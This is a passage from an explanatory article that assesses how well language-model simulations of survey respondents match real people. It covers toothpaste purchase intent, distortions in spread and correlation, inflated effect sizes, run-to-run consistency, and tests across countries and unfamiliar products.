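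Generating more simulated consumers would not make the panel equivalent to many more people, because its errors come mainly from the model misjudging particular products. Those errors would recur in a panel of 10,000 simulated consumers. Adding real participants would help. If the model's errors are unrelated to the sampling noise in the human answers, an ideal combination of the simulation and 40 real people would rank products about as well as 83 people.

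The estimate of 43 people is very uncertain because it is based on only 57 products. A correlation of 0.724 across 57 products has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.83. Even with human reliability fixed at 0.75, that interval corresponds to an equivalent sample of about 17 to 110 people. The comparison of formats is uncertain for the same reason. GPT-4o's text-only correlations were 0.720 for direct ratings and 0.675 for SSR, but this gap could easily be different for another 57 products.

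### Realistic answers without a useful ranking

Maier and colleagues left all demographic details out of the prompt in some runs. The table compares these runs with the corresponding runs that included those details, using SSR averaged over the six sets of statements.

| Model and stimulus | Attainment with details | Attainment without | Similarity with details | Similarity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
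| GPT-4o, text only | 82.5% | 47.4% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | 73.0% | 57.4% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | 90.6% | 15.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Without the details, the distributions looked more human, but the rankings got much worse. In the last row, the correlation with the full human sample was 0.14, which is not clearly different from zero with 57 products.

Both things can happen because the human surveys were so alike. The earlier distribution, with an average of 4.0, can serve as the typical survey. A less popular product might have 4%, 8%, 22%, 36% and 30% of its answers at 1 to 5, for an average of 3.8. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 9 points, so the similarity is 0.91. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, about two thirds of products are at least this close to the typical one. A predictor that returned the typical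 distribution for every product would therefore score around 0.9, but it could not rank the products.

The published similarity of 0.88 should be judged against that predictor's score, which serves as a floor. A researcher could calculate the floor by predicting each survey from the pooled human answers to the other 56. The similarity between two halves of each survey's human respondents would show how much of the gap between 0.88 and perfect similarity is sampling noise. With both figures, a reader could tell whether 0.88 reflects knowledge of the products or only of how Americans tend to answer this question.

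Maier and colleagues note that Gemini, when given no demographic details, reproduced the mean (4.0) and standard deviation (0.1) of the human averages. If the human standard deviation is really 0.2, Gemini matched only the mean. The simulated averages in the two image runs had standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.08, less than half of 0.2.

The paper attributes the lost ranking to the model's tendency, without a detailed persona, to rate everything positively and make too little use of the product information. Part of the loss, however, came from converting the written answers into numbers. Attainment was 64.3% when Gemini converted the answers and 15.5% when SSR converted the same ones, so the answers still contained product information, most of which SSR lost. The choice of reference statements also mattered a great deal, as the best single set reached 50.1%. The main text compares that 50%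 with 92% for the best set with demographic details. Without them, the averaged method behind the 90% result dropped from 90.6% to 15.5%.

Demographic details may also have helped in a way that has little to do with understanding products. Every survey had different participants, and each simulated panel copied the demographics of its own survey. If the people rating one product happened to have tighter budgets, both the human and the simulated ratings would be lower, and the simulation would get credit for ranking the product correctly. Showing every product to the same set of personas would remove this effect. That test would also be closer to how a company would use the simulation, since a company can't know the exact demographics of future participants.

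The simulations reproduced several demographic patterns. Purchase intent was highest among middle-aged people. GPT-4o matched this pattern, but Gemini missed the decline at older ages. Participants described their finances by choosing among six statements. Both models gave lower ratings when the persona had money problems, though GPT-4o overreacted to one of the more dramatic statements. The models did less well on gender and region, where the human differences were small, and only nine surveys recorded ethnicity. Maier and colleagues advise caution with subgroup results for this reason. Tigre and Souto (2026) go further in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* and argue that agreement on the overall result is the wrong target, because companies often base decisions on a particular group of customers.

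### What could a simpler model do?

Maier and colleagues compared the language models with LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They trained it on 28 randomly chosen surveys, tested it on the other 29, and repeated this 300 times. Its inputs were five demographic features of each participant, plus the product's category, its price tier and where the idea came from.

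| Method | Attainment | Distributional similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 64.6% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, follow-up rating | 83.2% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, SSR | 88.3% | 0.88 |

LightGBM did not have access to the product descriptions, so it treated two toothpastes with the same category, price tier and source as identical. Its 65% is a useful floor because it measures how much of the ranking depends on who took part in each survey and on broad facts that a product manager already knows. SSR's 24-point lead is good evidence that GPT-4o also used the descriptions.

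If a perfect simulation scores 115%, SSR covered 47% of the distance from this floor to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, it covered 67%. Either way, a substantial part of the 90% could be reached without a language model.

LightGBM is less suitable as a floor for distributional similarity. It appears to have predicted a single answer for each participant, which tends to make distributions too narrow, and its score of 0.80 is probably lower than a fixed typical distribution would get. A better test of ranking would also give the simpler model the product descriptions, for example by training it on their embeddings, though it might still do badly with only 28 products to learn from.

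The paper reports margins of about one percentage point for these attainment figures. These margins measure variation across 300 random splits of the same 57 surveys, so they leave out most of the uncertainty about how the methods would perform on new products.

### Reference statements tuned on the same surveys

Maier and colleagues did not train a model on the human answers, but they acknowledge that their hand-tuned reference statements might work less well elsewhere. According to hugobowne, Wiecki put the number of prompt revisions at "eight or ten" or the low double digits. That is modest for a project of this kind, but each revision could fit the method to quirks of the test data.

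LightGBM had to predict surveys it had not seen in training. A fair comparison would also test SSR on unseen surveys, by adjusting the statements on half of the surveys and scoring them on the other half. Vera Pichardo's pilot suggests that the choice of statements can have a large effect.

A different set of statements gave the best ranking in each of the four main combinations of model and stimulus: set 1 for GPT-4o with images, set 4 for GPT-4o with text, set 5 for Gemini with images and set 3 for Gemini with text. A generally better wording should have ranked best more than once. Picking the best set after seeing the results would mostly reward luck, so the averaged results are the ones to use. With images, averaging also raised GPT-4o's similarity from 0.82 for the best-ranking set to 0.88, and lowered its attainment by less than two points.

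The direct ratings needed no reference statements, so this particular tuning could not have inflated their 90% in the text-only run.

The closest thing to a new test was a question about how relevant each product idea was. Maier and colleagues wrote three new sets of statements for it and ran Gemini once. SSR reached an attainment of 82% and a similarity of 0.81, while follow-up ratings reached 91% and 0.62. SSR's success with new statements is encouraging, but the products and participants were the same. People who would buy a product probably also find it relevant, so a method that succeeds on one question is likely to succeed on the other. Follow-up ratings again ranked the products at least as well as SSR did.

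### Lower ratings and longer comments

The simulated consumers gave lower ratings than the real ones, especially to unattractive products. With GPT-4o, images and SSR, their average ratings had a mean of 3.77 and a standard deviation of 0.31. Maier and colleagues suggest that the simulated answers are less positively biased than human survey answers, and that their wider spread could help companies tell products apart.

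The wider spread of the simulated scores doesn't in itself add information, since doubling every difference between products would leave the ranking unchanged. A company should shrink the simulated differences before using them to forecast human ones. If the human standard deviation is 0.2, the best prediction of a human difference is the simulated difference multiplied by about 0.724 × 0.2/0.31, or slightly less than half. A fixed threshold, such as developing only products that average at least 3.8, would also need recalibrating, because some ideas that pass with real people would fail in the simulation.

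The simulated consumers' written answers were much more detailed than the human comments. Participants often wrote something like "It's good" when asked what they liked, while simulated consumers mentioned price, safety and possible side effects. Such comments may give a product team ideas to investigate, but they are weaker evidence of why real people like or dislike a product. In the sunscreen test in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, 94 Indian women rated three product ideas and explained their ratings. Their reasons improved predictions of purchase intent. The simulated reasons sounded plausible but often repeated claims from the product description instead of identifying what had persuaded or put off the respondent. A company that acted on the simulated reasons might lower a sunscreen's price when buyers actually distrusted its claims.

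### From stated intent to sales

The study has no purchase data, and the products were hypothetical, so it does not support hugobowne's description of the simulated consumers as matching "real human purchasing behaviour". The lower simulated ratings might be more honest than the human ones, as hugobowne also suggests, but only sales figures could show that.

Stated purchase intent is useful to companies. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012), a review of about 60 years of research, cites a 1989 finding that 70–90% of market research clients regularly measured it. Intentions predict sales imperfectly. Someone who intends to buy may first lose a job or face an expensive house repair, or the product may arrive late or get poor reviews. People who did not plan to buy sometimes do, though less often. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They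 Don't)* describes strong survey scores followed by poor sales as one of marketing's most persistent problems.

A simulation that closely matches stated intent could still predict sales well or poorly. Suppose that stable purchase intent correlates at 0.6 with eventual sales, and that the simulation correlates at 0.78 with intent. If the simulation contains no other information about sales, its correlation with them will be 0.78 × 0.6, or 0.47, but anything from about −0.03 to 0.97 is mathematically possible. To reach the high end, the simulation would have to leave out the politeness in human answers and keep what predicts buying, while at the low end it would keep the politeness and lose what predicts buying.

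Colgate-Palmolive, or any company with past surveys and launches, could measure this by simulating surveys on old product ideas and comparing the results with first-year sales. The human survey averages for the same products would be the baseline. The models' training data might include how well-known products sold, so the test should use products launched after that data ends. The test would also cover only ideas the company launched, which probably did well in surveys. That would narrow the range of purchase intent and weaken its correlation with sales for both human and simulated ratings.

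## Checking what one reliability score leaves out

Correlations do not show whether a simulation rates everything too low or exaggerates the differences between products. Percentage agreement compares one answer at a time, so it misses errors in how a person's answers fit together. A simulation can score close to the human test-retest ceiling and still mislead anyone who analyses its answers as if real people had given them. Most checks for these errors need no human answers beyond those the researcher already has.

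### Eight distortions in one simulated sample

Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 Americans and looked for eight such errors in the simulations. They compared demographic prompts with prompts that combined each person's interview and survey answers.

| Measure | Demographic prompt | Combined prompt | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a question's average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
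| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between answer distributions, in scale steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions, ignoring sign | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation that lies along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and political ideology, ignoring sign | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
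| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants (median) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Excess of money-maximising choices in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The combined prompt closed 46% to 64% of the gap on the first seven measures. The zeros in the last column are slightly too strict as targets, because the participants' answers two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.03 on both measures. The combined prompt's 0.16 is still about five times that difference.

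The measure for the games is how far the simulated players' average choice goes beyond the real players' in the direction that earns the player most, as a share of the money at stake. Richer prompts made no difference to it. But the measure excludes errors in the opposite direction, including a much larger one. With demographic prompts, 98% of simulated players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 64% of real players. The combined prompt reduced the simulated rate to 70%.

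The distortions also depend on the model. With demographic prompts, the older GPT-4o's answers varied almost as much as people's, so researchers should repeat these checks whenever they change models.

### Too little spread

Researchers can check the spread by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers to each question by that of the human answers, then taking the median over all questions. Counting the questions on which every simulated respondent gives the same answer is also useful. With demographic prompts, Park and colleagues' simulation produced the same answer for all 1,052 participants on three of 72 questions with ordered options, including the one about how happy they were.

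A ratio below 1 can be correct, because human answers contain random noise that a good prediction of someone's usual answer leaves out. If r is the retest correlation, a simulation that output everyone's stable answer would have √r times the spread of the real answers. Participants' retest correlation on the ordered questions was 0.76, so perfect predictions of stable answers would have a ratio of about 0.87, which happens to match the combined prompt's ratio. A conventional decision-tree model that Park and colleagues trained on the same questions had a ratio of 0.85. Predictions from demographics alone should vary even less, because they use less information to distinguish people.

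For a researcher who wants to know how many people hold an extreme view, the target ratio is instead close to 1. A simulation with a ratio of 0.70 will probably undercount these people.

The spread of answers can also shrink within a single respondent's questionnaire. In their audit of simulated Lithuanian employees, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated the standard deviation across each respondent's own answers. It averaged 1.19 points for real employees and 0.79 for simulated ones, who chose the ends of the scale less often and the midpoint more often. Simulation can therefore make someone with strong views for and against different things appear to have mild views on all of them. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) proposes two measures for flagging individual respondents whose answers contract in this way or fall outside the range that real people give.

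### Answers that fit together too well

Real people's opinions are only loosely related to one another. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26. A correlation of that size means that ideology accounts for about 7% of the variation in an attitude. At the demographic simulation's 0.57, it would account for 32%. A pollster who relied on that simulation would describe the country as much more polarised than it is.

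The check is to calculate the correlation between every pair of questions, once in the human data and once in the simulated data, and fit a line that predicts the simulated correlations from the human ones. A slope above 1 means the simulated answers are too closely related. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this method on scales instead of single questions. Language models received the answers of 816 Chinese participants to a 20-item personality test and filled in nine other psychological questionnaires for each person. The slope was 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 and above 1 for every model tested.

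Liu and colleagues suggest that the models behave like idealised participants whose answers contain no random error. Random error weakens correlations, so its absence could explain all of the 1.42 if the human scales had an average reliability of about 0.70 (1/1.42). Another likely cause is that the models derived every answer from the same 20 numbers. The prompt left out anything else that makes a person anxious but resilient, or cautious but optimistic.

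A researcher can separate the two explanations by first using Spearman's method to correct the human correlations for unreliability. For Park and colleagues' participants, a reliability of 0.76 implies that noise-free correlations would be about 1.3 times as strong as the observed ones. The simulated correlations were 1.74 times as strong as the observed ones with the combined prompt and 2.83 times as strong with the demographic prompt, so noise accounts for only part of the excess.

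Matching the average strength of human correlations isn't enough either. Random errors weaken correlations, so a poor simulation can match it by accident. When Park and colleagues used the participants' short self-descriptions as prompts, the simulated correlations were 1.48 times as strong as the human ones. This was the closest match in strength among the five kinds of prompt, but the simulation was the least accurate on survey questions. The error shows up in the pattern match, which measures how well the simulated correlations track the human ones from pair to pair. It was 0.80 for self-descriptions and 0.93 for the combined prompt.

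### Experimental effects that are too large

Researchers often measure the effect of an experiment with Cohen's d, the difference between the means of two conditions divided by the standard deviation within conditions. If simulated answers vary too little, d is too large even when the difference between the means is correct. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and the simulations. The last two columns of the table show how many people per condition a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

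| Experiment | d, participants | d, combined prompt | People needed, from participants' d | People needed, from simulated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent and judgments of harm | 0.41 | 0.81 | 94 | 25 |
| Fairness and emotional reactions | 0.37 | 2.71 | 45 in total | 4 in total |
| Benefits of stepping into a conflict | 0.90 | 5.18 | 21 | 3 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 1.62 | 145 | 8 |
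| Dehumanisation and willingness to harm | 0.04 | −0.06 | 10,075 | 4,265 |

A researcher who used the simulation to choose the trust study's sample size would recruit 8 people per condition instead of 145 and detect the real effect only about one time in ten. Demographic prompts did even worse on that experiment. All 513 simulated participants in one condition chose the same option, and only one of 539 chose it in the other, which gives an effect size (d) of 32.

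Reduced spread in the simulated answers explains 37% of the inflation in d with combined prompts and 54% with demographic prompts, measured on a log scale over the four experiments with clear human effects. The rest comes from larger differences between the conditions. Reporting the raw difference in scale points next to d shows which problem a simulation has.

The simulated effects were in roughly the right order. With the combined prompt, they correlated at 0.92 with the human effects, though the confidence interval, based on five experiments, runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The simulation is therefore more promising for choosing which of several experiments to run than for deciding how many people to recruit.

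The test set should include an experiment that had no clear effect on people. In the dehumanisation study, the participants' d was 0.04, but the demographic simulation produced a statistically significant d of 0.23. Each experiment is also worth checking separately. Park and colleagues trained an open-weight model on other participants' answers, including their answers in these experiments, and its median effect was exactly as large as the human one. But the model doubled the effect in the study of perceived intent and predicted no effect in the study of fairness.

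### A composite score and its parts

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit covers several properties at once by combining them in a single score from 0 to 1. They calculated it for 37 language models, each of which simulated the same 100 of the 263 employees using 11 facts about each person and the changes at their workplace.

The most informative baseline was a Gaussian copula fitted to answers from the 163 employees outside the simulated group. This statistical model generates random answers with realistic distributions and correlations.

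| Component | Weight | Real answers of the same 100 people | Copula | Best language model (MiniMax M3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of answers to each item | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Correlations between items | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Internal consistency of one scale | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Indirect effect | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Differences between groups | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
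| Composite score | | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The best of 37 language models only equalled the copula, a method that uses no knowledge of language or work. The copula had an advantage because it was fitted to 163 people's answers to the same questions. A company with that many answers would gain little from the language model on this measure, but a company with a new questionnaire would have no answers to fit a copula to.

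MiniMax M3 ranks first because of its score on the indirect effect. In the human survey, employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged at work, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. Multiplying the strengths of these two links (0.42 and 0.39) gives an indirect effect of 0.16, which MiniMax M3 reproduced almost exactly. The real answers of the 100 employees scored only 0.71 on this component, because the indirect effect in so small a group can easily be off by 0.15 by chance. With 37 models compared, one of them was quite likely to come close to 0.16 by luck. If MiniMax M3 had also scored 0.71 on this component, its composite score would have been 0.76.

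Averaging the 37 models' answers for each employee gave a score of 0.56, lower than any individual model's, because averaging removed most of the variation between employees.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested what would happen if a researcher used the simulated employees in place of real ones. They fitted a regression to each model's answers, predicting performance from attitudes and engagement, and tested it on 30% of the real employees. The same regression fitted to the other real employees explained 28% of the variance in performance, an R² of 0.28. The regressions fitted to simulated employees had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average performance for everyone. The regressions for four models matched the human figure, but the one for MiniMax M3 had an R² of −0.24.

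Predictions that are too low for everyone can have a negative R² even if they rank people well, and simulated answers were about half a point lower than human ones on average. Reporting the correlation between predicted and actual performance alongside R² would show whether a simple adjustment could correct the predictions.

The audit included a placebo test worth copying. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė picked seven indirect paths that showed no clear effect in the human survey. Four of them were statistically significant in the language models' pooled answers. That count overstates the problem somewhat, because the pooled sample was far larger than 263 and could make even tiny effects significant. The results for single models are better evidence, since each had only about 100 simulated employees. The median model produced two significant effects out of seven, and one model produced six. A researcher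 looking for new relationships in the simulated data would have found some that the human data do not support.

A classifier trained to tell real questionnaires from simulated ones is a good general check. Given one of each, it would pick out the simulated one about 99% of the time for the median language model, and MiniMax M3 was only slightly harder to detect. The classifier did no better than chance at telling the copula's answers from real ones.

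### When a simulation repeats itself better than people do

Run-to-run agreement is how often a simulation gives the same answer when run again with the same settings. Park and colleagues measured it by running their interview simulation twice for 200 participants.

| Measure | Same answer in two runs | Same people, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey questions | 96% | 80% |
| Personality questions | 92% | 58% |
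| Choices in economic games | 89% | 53% |

The combined prompt gave nearly the same results, with 95% on the survey questions.

Agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy. A program that prints "4" for every toothpaste and every customer would give the same answers every time. When Park and colleagues ran their prompt 200 times with no information about any person, an average of 98% of the runs gave the same answer to a question. The simulations of real players in the economic games had a similar problem. Predictions of which players would give or contribute more correlated at 0.84 between two runs, but at only 0.11 with the players' actual choices.

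The audit of Lithuanian employees also found that more reliable models did not always score higher overall. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer for the same 30 employees 20 times each. The median reliability across runs was 0.87, and 23 models were at or above 0.78, the human figure the audit uses for comparison. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the most consistent, at 0.93, but their composite scores of 0.61 and 0.59 were near the bottom. Qwen 3.5 had a reliability of only 0.60 but ranked sixth, with a composite score of 0.78.

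Comparing run-to-run agreement with human test-retest reliability is not quite fair, because people return after two weeks with a different mood and different things on their mind, while the model receives the same text again. Changing the prompt in ways that should not matter is a more demanding test. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English, the average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between two runs in the same language.

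*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) includes several tests of this kind. Besides repeating questions, a researcher can reword them or change how the survey is administered. The benchmark treats both too much and too little consistency as possible faults. Likewise, the target for logically linked questions is the human pattern of contradictions, so a simulation that never contradicts itself is unrealistic.

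Extra consistency helps in predicting a person's usual answer, but it causes trouble in piloting a new questionnaire, because the simulated answers will make the questionnaire look more reliable than it is. The internal consistency of the personality scales, for example, was 0.92 in Park and colleagues' interview simulation and 0.84 among the participants.

### Run-to-run agreement in the noise correction

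In the correction for noise in both the human answers and the simulation, a model's consistency appears only in the denominator. On the ordered survey questions, Park and colleagues' combined simulation correlated at 0.64 with the participants' answers. Human reliability was 0.76, and two runs of the simulation correlated at 0.98. The corrected correlation is

0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74

Correcting only for human noise would give 0.73. Human noise accounts for nearly all of the correction because the simulation has almost no noise of its own.

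Suppose a less consistent simulation had the same observed correlation of 0.64, but its two runs correlated at only 0.60. Its corrected correlation would be 0.95, even though single runs of the two simulations would be equally accurate. A researcher who reports a two-sided correction should therefore also report the uncorrected correlation and the correlation between runs.

Low consistency limits accuracy. If two runs correlate at 0.60, the expected correlation between a single run and people's stable answers is at most √0.60, or about 0.77. Higher consistency raises this limit, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

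### Stable but inaccurate answers about plant-based meat

Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested both stability and accuracy in a discussion paper, *Re-fielding Replicability of Silicon Sample-based Marketing Research*. They repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and recruited three human samples through the online platform Prolific. The data included 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, the blog of the research centre that published the paper, summarised the findings in *Consistently Wrong* (2026).

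| Source of the answers | Average pass rate for consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Simulation, a whole batch of respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Simulation, respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Simulation, a diverse set of personas expanded into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The best procedure made the simulations about as repeatable as the human samples. But average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate procedures improved alignment much less than they improved repeatability.

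A plausible reason is that choosing a varied set of personas first leaves less to chance in each wave. That would make the results steadier whether or not the personas resemble real shoppers.

Stability also varied with the kind of result. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly reproducible, but product perceptions, multi-question scales and relationships between variables were much less so. A company that wants to know why people avoid plant-based burgers should therefore test whether the reasons are stable, even if the number of people who avoid the burgers is.

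Steady results could especially mislead a company that surveys the market every month. If a food scandal halved demand for plant-based burgers, a simulation with the same model and prompts would keep producing the old estimate until someone added the news.

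## Testing other subjects, countries and unfamiliar products

Ranking toothpastes well does not show that a simulation will work on other subjects. People have written a great deal about toothpaste in reviews and online forums, and language models learn from such text. Maier and colleagues think this is probably why their simulated consumers did well, and they expect the method to fail on subjects that people have seldom written about. They could not test that expectation with their surveys, because all 57 products, though hypothetical, were familiar kinds of personal care product.

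People can also answer less consistently when a subject is unfamiliar. Converse found steadier answers among people who cared about an issue, and someone who has never thought about snack bars made from cricket flour may well answer differently next week. A low score on a new subject can therefore come from the model's errors, people's inconsistency or both. Even when the human ceiling hasn't been measured, a simple predictor can set a lower bound on it. If the predictor is right 39% of the time, the ceiling on those answers must be at least 39%, so human inconsistency can't fully explain a model's score of 25%.

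### US attitudes and values in 63 countries

Chen and colleagues used the same models, prompts and scores on two surveys, so their benchmark directly tests whether a result on one survey carries over to the other. They took 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with about 100 respondents per question. Their main floor was the demographic lookup described earlier, and the table shows how far each model's single answers fell behind it.

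| Model | US attitudes, points behind | Values in 63 countries, points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.1 | 13.9 |

Asking for probabilities reduced the smallest gap on the values questions to 11 points. On the US questions, the best models only tied with the floor, a lookup table based on demographics. That floor was easy to improve, since a logistic regression on the same demographics was right three points more often.

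On the values questions, the gap between the models and the lookup table looks much smaller when near misses count. Exact-match scoring treats a prediction of 7 on a ten-point scale as wrong if the person answered 8. Sonnet's average error was 1.84 scale points, compared with 1.74 for the lookup table.

The lookup table also had a large advantage because Chen and colleagues built it from the answers of half of the real respondents, including people from the same countries. A company with a new question has no such answers. The comparison is a good reason to use existing survey data, but it doesn't show that a simulation is useless for new questions.

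It is also unclear why the models did worse on the second survey, because the countries, subjects and lengths of the scales all changed at once. Scoring only the American respondents to the World Values Survey would show how much of the drop comes from the change in countries.

Chen and colleagues did not measure a human ceiling. The lookup table scored 39% on the values questions, so we know the models could have done better, but not how much better. People rarely repeat themselves exactly on a ten-point scale, so the ceiling could be well below the roughly 80% that Park and colleagues found when they retested people on General Social Survey questions.

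### Exaggerated groups and wrong targets

Companies often use surveys to choose which customers to target, and Chen and colleagues tested how a simulation would affect that choice. For each question, they found the demographic group most likely to answer at the high end of the scale and measured the gap between it and the group least likely to. With single answers from Sonnet, the median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the US questions and 2.5 times on the values questions. The simulated top group was wrong in 50% of the US cases and 72% of the values cases.

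Some of this twofold to fourfold inflation probably comes from sample size. Chen and colleagues calculated the human gaps from the full surveys, with tens of thousands of answers, and the simulated gaps from about 100 respondents per question. Suppose exactly half of every political group agreed with a statement. If 100 real people fell evenly into seven groups, the highest and lowest groups would still differ by about 35 points by chance. Drawing human samples of the same size would show how much of the inflation is real.

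Chance cannot explain the most extreme results. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% in the simulations, and chance would contribute only about 6% in a sample of 100. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people's answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while simulated answers differed by 74. The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smaller ones. Park and colleagues' results with demographic prompts show the same problem in the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

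Misidentifying the top group matters less if the groups are nearly tied. The share of people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges from 13% to 24% across political groups, so a bank that targeted the wrong group would choose one at most 11 percentage points below the top group. Reporting that gap alongside the share of wrong choices would show whether the errors are large.

### Pew's test of US public opinion

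In a test published on 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center compared high-quality opinion polls with AI-generated survey data from "digital twins", simulated respondents that each copy an individual's profile. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith also reported exaggerated differences between groups, which agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues.

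The human noise that matters for a national percentage is mainly sampling error. A simple random sample of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and a group that makes up a tenth of that sample has a margin of about 4.4 points. A 4-point error would be clear evidence against a simulation's national estimate, but could be due to chance for the smaller group. Large subgroup errors are the most convincing evidence against a simulation when they recur in the same direction on many questions.

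### A test with unpublished results

The General Social Survey has been public for decades, so a model may reproduce its results from memory. Testing the model on unpublished human answers is one way to rule this out.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on choices between life stories. They wrote 28 stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, hobbies and death, and varied details such as income and age at death. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public.

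This study did measure the noise in human answers, by showing about 2,000 people one of their earlier pairs again four weeks later. People chose the two stories in a pair about equally often, so a correlation here equals the share of choices that match minus the share that don't.

| Prediction of one person's choice | Correlation | Matching choices |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
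| GPT-5.4, choosing directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The story that most people prefer (estimate) | 0.41 | 71% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

The 71% is the best a predictor could do if it had to choose one story without knowing anything about the person, according to the noise model that Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted to their data. GPT-5.4 came close, so it was good at identifying what the typical American prefers. The researchers estimate that it picked the majority's choice in 86% of pairs when choosing directly and 92% when reasoning, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points for each.

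Predicting individuals would require more. A perfect simulation of each person would be right between 74% and 85% of the time, by the formula for two options. Abdel Haq and colleagues added each person's age, gender and family situation to the prompt, and then eight answers about attitudes to things like risk and money, but neither made a meaningful difference.

Abdel Haq and colleagues used a regression to predict the human choices from the varied details and the identity of the two stories. It explained 20% of the variance, while GPT-5.4's choices explained at most 13% (0.36²). It helped that the regression could express a slight preference as a probability, but it needed nearly 30,000 human choices, whereas GPT-5.4 needed none.

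GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices better when it reasoned first, but this setting was worse for measuring trade-offs. After reasoning, it valued a longer life relative to income more than twice as much as people did, compared with about 45% more when it chose directly. The order of the two stories affected its direct choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's choices, and in the opposite direction. Asking about every pair in both orders would cancel most of this effect and cost little.

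GPT-5.4 could not have memorised the results of this survey. It may still have learned from older research on how people value income and longevity, and it has certainly learned from novels, obituaries and forum posts about what makes a good life. Its success is therefore evidence that a model can answer new questions about a subject people have written about extensively. This result doesn't show how well a model would do on subjects with little written about them.

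### Logos and colours

Product tests often depend on pictures. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, repeated six published experiments on logos and colours with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. They gave each model its instructions in two formats, making four versions of the simulation. All four versions could tell a round logo from an angular one, but none reproduced more than two of the six human effects.

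In one experiment, people expected a product to be more comfortable if the brand's logo was round rather than angular. GPT-4o-mini rated the angular logo higher for comfort, 6.8 against 6.5, with the explanation that an angular logo suggested better support. A company that relied on GPT-4o-mini to choose a logo for a sofa would have chosen the wrong one. GPT-5.4-mini rated the round logo higher, as people did.

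Counting significant effects is a crude way to score a simulation, though. People rated descriptive logos as more authentic than less descriptive ones by 1.07 points. GPT-4o-mini's difference was 0.23 points, about a fifth as large, but it counted as a success because the model's ratings varied so little that even a small difference was significant. Before the researchers added any evidence to the prompt, the simulated ratings had less than half the spread of the human ratings across the four versions.

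Tsai and Lai did not repeat the experiments with people, so the benchmark is the published result. This matters most for the smaller studies, such as the comfort experiment. Even if its published effect is exactly right, a repeat with the same number of new people (69) would find a significant effect only about 60% of the time. A model that misses one such effect may therefore be doing no worse than another human sample. Missing at least four of the six effects is harder to explain this way, especially because low variation makes it easier to get a significant result.

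The six experiments were published between 2016 and 2019, before the training data of either model ended. The findings may have been in that data, yet the models still failed to reproduce them, so having a result in the training data does not guarantee a good score. When Tsai and Lai put the published results into the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini reproduced six of seven outcomes (one experiment had two). This shows that the model can follow evidence about a known effect, but the company would have no such evidence to supply for a new kind of logo.

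### Choices between bundles of features

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, such as two laptops with different prices and screens. Their choices show how much each feature matters to them. Market researchers use the method to set prices, and political scientists use it to study voters. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) used five LLMs to repeat six political studies on subjects such as immigration and housing.

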